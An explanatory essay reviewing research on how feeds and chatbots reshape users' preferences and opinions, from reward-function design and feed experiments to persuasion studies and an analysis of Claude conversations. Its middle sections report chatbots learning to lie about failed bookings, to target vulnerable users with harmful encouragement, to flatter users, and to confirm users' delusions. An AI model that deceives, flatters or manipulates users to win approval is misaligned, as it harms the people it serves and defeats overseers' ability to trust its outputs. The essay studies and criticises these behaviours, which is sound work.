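In Plato's *Phaedrus*, the god Theuth offers King Thamus the invention of writing as an aid to memory. Thamus objects that people will depend on writing and that it will only remind them of things. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films. Hardly anyone now worries about writing or radio serials. Sceptics expect worries about feeds and chatbots to seem just as odd once people are used to these technologies.

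Alarm is poor evidence of harm, as the sceptics say, but earlier media did change people. Thamus correctly predicted that people would depend on writing, even if they gained far more than they lost. Printing allowed the ideas of the Reformation to spread on a mass scale, as Jedlička recalls in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). People who grow up with a medium also judge it partly by standards they learned from it, so their comfort with it doesn't settle whether it was good for them. A radio serial was the same for every child who listened, so the history of older media is least informative about systems that adjust to each person's responses.

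### Rewarding a system for people's responses

Engineers train some recommenders by reinforcement learning. The software tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to choose the actions that earn more. For a feed, the reward might be the number of clicks. The software can get more clicks from a user by showing her more of what she already likes, or by showing her things that change her into someone who clicks more. A click earns the same reward either way, so training favours whichever method gets more clicks, even if nobody intends to change her.

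A newspaper editor who depends on sales has a similar incentive to change his readers, and Galbraith thought manufacturers acted on this kind of incentive. But an editor has to think of a way to do it, and he may be ashamed to use it. Reinforcement learning can find a way by trial and error, and the system's designers may never notice.

Researchers are still developing systems with this kind of reward. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a language model that predicts from a user's history whether she would, for example, like, share or dislike a video. A recommender proposes several videos for the same user, and the predicted reactions become its reward. Developers can therefore train the recommender on simulated users before using it with real ones.

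An incentive to change people's tastes does not show that the software actually changes them, because it may never find a method that works and tastes may be hard to change.

### Ten days of a news feed

Suppose Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to show what goes wrong when engineers assume that people's preferences never change. If the assistant is supposed to do what Alice wants, its designers must decide whether it should follow her earlier request or her later one. The decision is harder if the assistant helped to change her mind.

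The model divides time into steps. At step t, the world is in a state s_t, and the person is in a "cognitive state" θ_t, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system then takes an action a_t. This action affects the probabilities of both the next state of the world and her next cognitive state, so the system can influence her preferences. A reward function R_θ gives the value that someone in cognitive state θ would put on a step. She can value the same step highly in one cognitive state and little in another. Standard methods use a single R for every step, which obscures which cognitive state the evaluation comes from.

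Suppose a woman reads a news feed every day for ten days, and each day it shows her either quiet or sensational content. At first she values a day of quiet content at 5 and a day of sensational content at 3. One day of sensational content changes her tastes, and from then on she values quiet content at 1 and sensational content at 9.

If the feed always shows quiet content, her tastes never change, and the total is 10 × 5 = 50. If it always shows sensational content, the total depends on whose tastes the designers use:

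- By her tastes on each day, the first day is worth 3 and the other nine are worth 9 each, which makes 84.
- By her initial tastes, all ten days are worth 3 each, which makes 30.
- By her final tastes, all ten days are worth 9 each, which makes 90.

A designer who judges each day of the feed by the woman's tastes that day gives her authority over each day as she lives it, but no say over who she becomes. Using her initial tastes gives authority to the woman who first opened the app, as when the assistant holds Alice to her original instructions. Using her final tastes gives authority to the woman she has become because of the feed. Adding up each day's clicks amounts to choosing the first of these rules, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, so it is not a neutral way to run a feed.

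The sum of 84 is also meaningful only if a 3 from the old tastes and a 9 from the new ones measure the same thing. The woman may click three times as often on the sensational stories without being three times as well off.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for such a system. Several depend on what would happen if the system did nothing. The table is based on the assumption that the woman would then read quiet content and keep her initial tastes.

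| Objective | How it judges the ten days | Result in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By her tastes on each day | Sensational, 84 to 50 | Often rewards the system for changing her |
| Final reward | By her tastes at the end | Sensational, 90 to 50 | Ignores any objections she had earlier |
| Initial reward | By her tastes at the start | Quiet, 50 to 30 | Can hold her to tastes she would have outgrown |
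| Natural shifts reward | By the tastes she would have had without the system | Quiet, 50 to 30 | Gives up on helping her develop better tastes than she would have had anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her tastes on each day, but the system may not affect how they develop | Quiet, the only plan allowed | May leave the system little to do |
| Myopic reward | By today's tastes, ignoring the future | Quiet, 5 to 3 on the first day | Some harmful influence pays off at once |
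| Privileged reward | By tastes that someone has declared correct | Depends on the tastes chosen | Someone has to choose them |
| ParetoUD | No tastes she could come to have may judge the result worse than if the system had done nothing | Quiet | May rule out everything except doing nothing |

If the feed relied on her initial tastes, it would have nothing to gain by giving her new ones. But if she had opened the app with a taste for sensational content, the feed would go on supplying it even after she had changed her mind. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that follows his initial preferences encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps him in it because he wanted it at the start.

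Final reward, which judges a system by the preferences people have at the end, gives the system the most freedom to influence them. According to Carroll and colleagues, training chatbots on human ratings usually works in a similar way, because people rate a reply after reading it. A chatbot can therefore earn a good rating by winning the reader over, for instance with flattery.

Another idea is to stop the system from planning ahead. A feed that considers only one day shows the woman quiet content, because 5 is more than 3. Over two days, sensational content scores higher, 12 to 10. But planning ahead can prevent harm too. Misleading headlines get clicks today but lose readers' trust later, and only a system that plans further ahead can account for that loss. This was one reason YouTube explored longer planning. Carroll and colleagues concluded that no planning period reliably removes the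 incentive to influence people.

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal, and "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability". A plan passes only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing by every set of tastes the person could come to have. If several plans pass, the system picks one that can't be improved by some of her possible tastes without becoming worse by others. In the example, every day of sensational content loses 2 points by her initial tastes, so only the all-quiet plan passes. By her changed tastes, ten quiet days are worth 10 and ten sensational ones 90, but a gain by one set of tastes can't offset a loss by another.

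The rule also favours whatever would have happened anyway. Suppose that without the feed she would have read a sensational newspaper every day. She would then lose 8 points on each quiet day, judged by her changed tastes, so the rule would keep her on sensational content.

Carroll and colleagues concluded that designers face a trade-off. If designers allow only influence that is clearly good by everyone's standards, including those of all the person's possible selves, their systems may do very little. But if they decide for themselves which influence is acceptable, they may influence people in ways they should not. The researchers were still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of how to do it.

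We cannot tell from the numbers which influence is acceptable. If a teacher gave the girl poetry, instead of a feed giving her sensational stories, she might find the first day dull and then love poetry for the other nine. The totals would be the same, but most people would approve of the teacher. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story can make the influence in their own examples seem welcome without changing the mathematics. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that when a person's preferences change, which ones an AI system should follow depends on why they changed. A view the person reached by thinking over the information deserves more weight than one they gave without considering it.

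Theories of autonomy cover some of what the numbers don't measure, such as whether the influence was hidden and whether the person could still question it. Frankfurt would also ask whether she wants to be moved by her new taste. Carroll and colleagues admit that their model can't represent such a wish directly, and suggest using reward functions that evaluate changes from one set of tastes to another. Kanwal and Tran go further and treat how people's preferences develop as the main thing designers should manage.

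The model also assumes that designers know how people's tastes change and what doing nothing would mean, but in practice they would have to guess at both. The model's examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can go wrong, but not how often.

### A chatbot trained on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a chatbot on users' ratings could teach it to influence those users. LLMs are large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The researchers started with a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down, then repeated the process.

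The users talked about personal problems, tried to book tickets, or asked about risky choices or politics. At first the chatbot behaved acceptably, apart from some of its advice on risky choices. Within a few rounds it was encouraging harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement and telling others that failed bookings had gone through. It also left out the drawbacks of risky choices, which made users more likely to go ahead, and agreed with extreme political views.

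In another test, only 2 per cent of the users with personal problems rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these few from what it knew of their backgrounds, and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Personalization made this possible. When companies pay people to rate replies, the chatbot usually knows nothing about the rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

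The remedies had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples to the training did little to stop the harmful behaviour, although it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

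The experiment involved no real people, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. It therefore shows what training can do when such users exist, but not how common they are. The chatbot mostly learned to please users, deceive them or sway a single decision within one or two exchanges, and the researchers did not test whether users' lasting preferences changed. In exploratory tests with up to ten steps, training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. The study is good evidence for the first part of the worry about feeds, that a system can learn to influence the people who reward it, but offers little evidence that a system can give them new tastes.

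### What followed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had started to flatter them. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but that the company released it because users in a trial rated it well. OpenAI later withdrew the update.

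Unlike the simulated study, this case involved a real product with real users. It is weaker evidence about causes, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and said only that each may have played a part. It also does not show that the model picked out vulnerable people.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users soon tire of, but it would not help the woman with the news feed, who is more satisfied on nine days out of ten because the feed has changed her.

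Later research looked at groups as well as individual users. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied the misbehaviour that can emerge when language models compete for audiences. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) examines people with different politics choosing different models. If each model learns from its own users, the models may move apart, and each group could then hear more of its own opinions from its chatbot. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a feedback loop that may instead make a system's users more alike, because its recommendations can contaminate the data engineers later use to train it.

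### When institutions need people less

A feed can change what a woman wants, but AI may also affect whether anyone responds to her wants. Kulveit and co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by machines. All three respond to people partly because they need people to take part. A factory that needs the women of the village as workers has to offer wages and hours they will accept. If machines can do the work, it can ignore what the women want.

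Jedlička summarises how institutions could slowly stop serving people's interests, in a process that people might be unable to reverse. In the economy, AI would replace workers and take over decisions from people. In culture, AI-generated material would increasingly determine which ideas spread, and some of it might exploit people's weaknesses. The state could become an efficient administration run by AI, in which citizens have no effective part.

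Suppose the children in Bisin and Verdier's model copied a chatbot instead of a random adult. The views of other adults in the village would then have less influence on the next generation, and those of the company behind the chatbot might have more. The villagers' wants might also stay the same while nobody had to take them into account any more. Oshana would count that as a loss of autonomy, though Frankfurt would not.

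*Gradual Disempowerment* cites a similar 2019 warning by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He thought machine learning would make people better at getting what they can measure, which could lead to a slow catastrophe. For example, it is much easier to measure a reader's clicks than whether she is glad of her new tastes.

Jedlička welcomes the attention Kulveit and co-authors give to institutions but objects that their argument treats technology as the driver of events and people as onlookers. He thinks they describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who expect to lose their jobs or their say in government may organise, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did when they demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. People's beliefs about AI may matter as much as what it does,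 just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while the Chinese government can control both the technology and the public debate about it.

These are good objections to the idea that people will lose influence everywhere at the same rate and without resisting. They don't show that resistance will succeed, and Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and co-authors predict that employers will need workers less. They also expect security forces equipped with AI to be able to contain a revolt. If they are right, people have the best chance of securing laws and rights while institutions still depend on their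 work and cooperation.

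## What have experiments found about feeds, writing assistants and opinions?

The chatbot that learned to flatter and deceive its users was trained on simulated people. Researchers test whether feeds and chatbots change real people's minds by randomly assigning people to different feeds or assistants and comparing the groups. They can measure exposure (what people see) and attitudes (how they answer questions about politics or policy). Lasting preferences are harder to measure, because researchers have to test people again long after they stop using the assigned feed or chatbot. Exposure can change a lot without affecting attitudes. For example, someone may see half as many angry posts about the other party and still dislike its voters as much as before.

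### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to change what some users saw. One group got a feed that showed the newest posts first instead of using Meta's ranking. In other experiments, the researchers removed reshared posts, removed political advertisements, or showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. The feeds changed considerably, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or other political attitudes.

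One reason may be that users saw little politics to begin with. According to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, most of what they saw came from like-minded friends, pages and groups, but only a small proportion of it was explicitly about politics or news.

These results don't rule out a political effect from ranking. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking may change what people post. If angry posts reach more readers, politicians may write angrier ones, and users with a chronological feed will see those too. The users had also been reading ranked feeds before the experiments began. If the ranking had already changed their views, a few months without it might not change them back.

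### Turning X's ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested that last possibility on X, formerly Twitter, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, chosen at random. About a quarter of the users had been on the chronological feed beforehand. Among this group, 25 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed came to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Across all the questions on policy and current events, switching made opinions more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person who switched would be more conservative than about 55 per cent of those who did not.

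Switching people the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, had no detectable effect on their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because of the accounts people follow. X's algorithm promoted posts by political activists and showed fewer from news organisations, whose posts made up 11 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 27 per cent of the chronological one. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those who switched away from it kept following the same kinds of accounts, so they still saw posts from any activists the algorithm had led them to follow. Something similar may have happened on Facebook and Instagram.

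Another explanation is that the two groups were different kinds of people. The algorithmic feed was X's default, and people who had turned it off may react to it differently from people who never did. Gauthier and colleagues could adjust for age and education but not for traits such as a desire for control. They also found that the shift came mainly from Republicans and independents.

The algorithm did not change which party people supported or their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other one. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

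Following an account is better evidence of a lasting preference than a survey answer, because people chose to do it and it affects what they see later. But it takes only one tap, and it happened on X. To meet Bowles's condition, participants would have to behave differently away from X too, for example by reading different newspapers. They also answered the final survey while still on their assigned feeds, so we don't know how long their new opinions lasted.

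### Reordering hostile and constructive posts

X's algorithm changes many features of a feed at once, but *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of changing only one. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic rules. For seven days, the extension moved these posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's.

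On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer than a control group did, and people who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. The true effects could be close to zero or about twice these estimates. The posts also affected how angry and sad people said they felt while reading, but a survey after the experiment found no clear difference in emotions. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

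Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a similar six-month experiment with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, testing five rankings. One promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and careful reasoning, and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum. Together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of growth. The change was still tiny for any one person, about 0.03 standard deviations on the researchers' index of polarization.

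The people whose feeds included extra news became less polarized but did no better on questions about the news, so learning the facts the researchers asked about doesn't seem to explain the change. The rankings also had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence, and they made people's reported experiences on the platforms slightly worse.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because writers would then have a reason to post more constructively. That is plausible, but an experiment on a small share of users can't test it. The participants also answered the last survey while the extension was still running, so the result suggests that a better feed can keep people slightly less hostile while they use it, but doesn't show whether this would last after they stop.

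Short experiments on YouTube point to small effects too. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes three studies that varied how one-sided the recommended videos were on gun policy or the minimum wage.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Feeds show people what others think, while writing assistants suggest words for people's own opinions. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey leaned that way. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most participants did not notice the bias. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers,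 said that writing with an assistant "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

In March 2026, *Science Advances* published a larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues at Cornell and partner universities. About 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with the help of a biased assistant. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the assistant took left-wing positions on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right-wing ones on fracking and voting rights for convicts. Participants moved towards its position on each issue. *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, puts the shift at about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale.

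The researchers also showed some participants similar suggestions as plain text, which changed their views less, so the content of the arguments can't explain the whole effect. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports the researchers' explanation that people partly persuade themselves by writing the biased view. But Particle.news reports that views shifted even when people did not accept the suggested text, which self-persuasion explains less well. These participants may have taken the suggestions as a sign of what reasonable people think, or had the assistant's points in mind when they answered the survey.

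Warning people that the assistant was biased, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce its influence. Williams-Ceci said this surprised the team, because earlier research had found that such warnings protect people against misinformation. But the result fits the research on nudges, where disclosure also made no difference.

Suggestions of this kind already appear in email and word processors, as Williams-Ceci told PsyPost in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. But the researchers had set their assistant to favor one side, so their results are better evidence of what a company or government could do with a slanted assistant than of what ordinary assistants do now. In 2023, the team was still trying to find out how long the change lasts, according to AIhub.

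### Slant that nobody asked for

A company may produce a slanted assistant without meaning to persuade anyone, because any summary of an event leaves things out. For example, 65,000 workers in Seattle stopped work for several days in February 1919. One accurate summary could focus on their pay and another on the disruption to the city, and readers might form different views about strikes. A language model's emphasis depends on the text it learned from and on later training, which developers often use to make it avoid offensive language. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* argues that these models also favour majority accounts of history, because they predict text based on how often it occurs.

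*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether emphasis of this kind affects readers. The researchers gave 1,912 Americans summaries of the Seattle strike and of 1968 student protests for a curriculum that included the histories of minority groups. Some participants read Wikipedia's summaries, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which had been asked for a standard, liberal or conservative account. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

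Readers of the Wikipedia summaries averaged 3.47, and readers of GPT-4o's standard summaries averaged 3.57. The average was 3.67 for the deliberately liberal summaries and 3.36 for the conservative ones. The standard summaries therefore had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones, although nobody had asked for a slant. The effect of the standard summaries was 0.14 standard deviations, about as large as that of X's algorithm. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also tended to give liberal accounts of many similar events, even with simpler instructions.

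The result for the standard summaries is less secure than the average suggests. When Shu and colleagues looked separately at liberals, moderates and conservatives, they found no clear effect in any group, and a further analysis found moderate evidence that there was none. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but there should still have been some sign of a real one.

The experiment shows that two accurate accounts can lead to different opinions, but not which of them is slanted, because Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline either. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may lean more, less or in another direction. Participants gave their opinions straight after reading, so a difference of a tenth of a point may not have lasted a week.

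### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Shu's participants read a fixed text, but a chatbot can answer objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders. The chatbots were instructed to persuade people, and the human persuaders could win up to £1,000. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was human. The chatbots used several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are newer than the one in Shu's study.

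The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with a non-political chat, and how many points further the chatbots moved them.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, on issues they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
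| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The chatbots' main advantage seems to have been speed. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the chatbots write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the chatbots were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. This limit also cut the checkable factual claims they made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, those who made more claims were more persuasive.

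The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of the claims were false. These are correlations, so they don't prove that claims cause persuasion, though slowing the chatbots down was an experimental change. They are still evidence against the idea that chatbots persuade people mainly by teaching them facts. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

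In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a chatbot raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of this influence faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people about the same policies again, typically ten months after their conversations. In this group, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had spoken to a chatbot about Save the Children no longer gave detectably more when they received a new £1 bonus. Still, a 1.9-point shift is surprisingly durable for one short conversation. Repeated conversations might add to the effect or keep it from fading, but the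 study did not test this.

The study is realistic in some ways, since campaigns already argue with voters by text message. But the participants were paid to talk, while a campaign first has to get voters to talk to its chatbot for a quarter of an hour. The persuaders were also all strangers. The girl's teacher may write more slowly than a chatbot, but the girl knows her and may have good reason to trust her.

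### Do shared assistants make people more alike?

If millions of people use the same few assistants, their writing may become more similar. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote essays with help from different language models. The similarity of the essays depended on how varied the model's suggestions were. The paper also describes a study in which Indian writers who used an AI system drifted towards Western norms, describing their own festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms. This is worse than many people using the same phrases, because the writers presumably knew more about the festivals than their final text showed.

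AI help may also mislead readers about the writer. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies how readers' perceptions of writers and their opinions differ when the writers have used AI. If assistants make people sound alike, readers may think those people agree more than they do.

The evidence that people's opinions are becoming more alike is less direct. *IssueBench* (2025) used about 2.5 million realistic writing requests on 212 political issues and found that different models had very similar biases on most of them. Switching to another company's assistant may therefore not change the slant a person gets. Naaman's team found that a biased assistant can shift people's opinions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* combines these ideas and warns that one biased model could sway a whole population.

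But swaying a population doesn't necessarily make its members more alike. Suppose two people rate a policy 1 and 3 on a five-point scale, and their assistant's position is 4. If each moves up by half a point, they end at 1.5 and 3.5, as far apart as before. If each moves a quarter of the way towards the assistant's position, they end at 1.75 and 3.25, which narrows the gap from 2 points to 1.5. The average shift is half a point in both cases, so we need to know how far each person moved to tell them apart.

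Research on political sorting suggests that the slant could also diverge between models if each one learns from its own users. To find out which tendency is stronger, researchers would have to spend several years following people who use different assistants for ordinary work. For now, there is better evidence that assistants make people's writing more alike than that they make people's opinions more alike.

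### Whose opinion is it afterwards?

People often change their minds because they have learned something, which doesn't reduce their autonomy. So the size of a shift in opinion doesn't show whether someone has become less self-governing. Christman and Colburn ask what would happen to a desire if the person found out where it came from, and the same question applies to opinions. The co-writing study comes closest to testing this, because researchers told some participants after they had written that the assistant was biased. These participants' views stayed closer to the assistant's.

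Participants may have adopted the view after thinking about the arguments. Or they may have been unable to undo the influence, since learning that an assistant is biased doesn't tell a person what she would have thought without it. A survey about the death penalty can't distinguish these cases. Researchers could record a person's opinion before and after she writes, show her both answers and the assistant's suggestions, and ask which answer she stands by.

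Hackenburg's chatbots appear to do better because they gave people reasons, as rational persuasion requires. But people must also be able to check those reasons, and the chatbots made 37 claims in about 14 minutes, or roughly one every 23 seconds. The researchers had told the chatbots to offer information because earlier work had found that this persuades people best. That may count as acting manipulatively on Klenk's definition, since they chose the method for its effect on opinions. The debaters had much the same motive, but their slower replies gave people more time to think. Limiting the speed and length of a chatbot's replies might protect people's control over their own views, though people who want a lot of accurate information would get less of it.

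The users who switched to X's algorithm chose which activists to follow and can unfollow them. Friedman would ask whether they endorse those choices on reflection. Oshana would be more interested in who decides what the algorithm promotes, because users can leave the feed but can't change its rules.

Researchers also can't learn much from seven weeks on a feed or 14 minutes with a chatbot about what years of daily use might do. To detect changes as slow as those in Germany, they would have to compare people who grew up with different feeds and assistants, and they would have the same trouble ruling out other differences between the groups.

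## What happens when people take personal decisions to a chatbot?

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to discuss policy with a chatbot. People who ask one whether to leave a partner or what to write to an estranged brother do so without being paid, and they can return to the same question every night. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of use in *Who's in Charge?*, analysing 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, between 12 and 19 December 2025.

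### Beliefs, value judgments and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is scrubland when endangered species live there. It might push her, without her noticing, to put economic needs above the environment. Or it might draft a public comment for her that misstates her position, which she then sends.

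A transcript seldom shows what a person values or what they do afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that could lead to disempowerment. They compare it to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls a patient's access to drugs and explains the illness, so the potential exists even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interests.

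The table gives the rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Category | What counts as severe | Conversations rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms delusions or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the chatbot | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the chatbot, in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

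A conversation counts as severe in the first row because of what the chatbot tells the user, and in the other two rows because of how much the user lets the chatbot decide.

### How language models rated the conversations

Language models analysed the conversations, and no researcher read them. A small model first discarded those with little bearing on the subject, such as requests for help with code, leaving 110,233. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe in every category. It also looked for four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, being attached to it, depending on it, and being vulnerable, for example because of a crisis. Language models then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group.

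To check the ratings, a person also rated 50 of the conversations. Opus 4.5's ratings matched the person's exactly 74 per cent of the time and were within one level 96 per cent of the time. That is good enough for comparing topics, but not for establishing how common the rarest cases are. If the model wrongly rated 1 conversation in 10,000 as severe, these errors would account for more than half of the severe cases in the table's last row. A test on 50 conversations could not detect an error rate that small. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise estimates. The rates are also per conversation, so a hundred severe conversations might come from a hundred people or from five who return every day.

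Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent, though a chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5 per cent. The rate was about 5 per cent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 per cent for software development. About 40 per cent of conversations involved software development, which partly explains why the overall rates are low.

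Where users' beliefs were at risk, Claude most often agreed with what they already suspected. It rarely invented things outright. Some users thought colleagues or intelligence services were following them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". They then came back with larger theories, and most conversations of this kind escalated. In conversations about values, users kept asking questions like "am I wrong?", and Claude called their partners toxic or manipulative. Anthropic stresses that users asked for these verdicts and mostly accepted them without argument.

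Some of the verdicts may have been right. In Nussbaum's account, Vasanti saw her husband's beatings as an ordinary part of a wife's life. If a chatbot had told her they were abuse, she would have learned something true. But the rating guidelines favour offering several perspectives without imposing a judgment, so the reply might have counted as a risk to her values. A chatbot has good reason to be careful because it hears only one side of a marriage, but offering several perspectives on a beating is not neutral either.

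A few conversations contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of all conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of them. In 0.018 per cent, users seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Some of these users later wrote, "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, because someone who regrets a message may never go back and tell the chatbot.

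### Why people approve

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

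These ratings could mean that people like conversations that are bad for them. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that people may have a robust desire to defer. Someone who has agonised over a letter for a week may approve of a finished draft because she wanted one. We don't know how she would have rated a reply that asked about her values instead.

In the same rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic's release of new models at about that time can't by itself explain the rise, which continued for months. A shift towards riskier topics can't by itself explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics. People may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. Or they may have sent fewer ratings about basic mistakes as Claude made fewer of them, so that personal conversations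 became a larger share of those rated. The data cannot separate these explanations.

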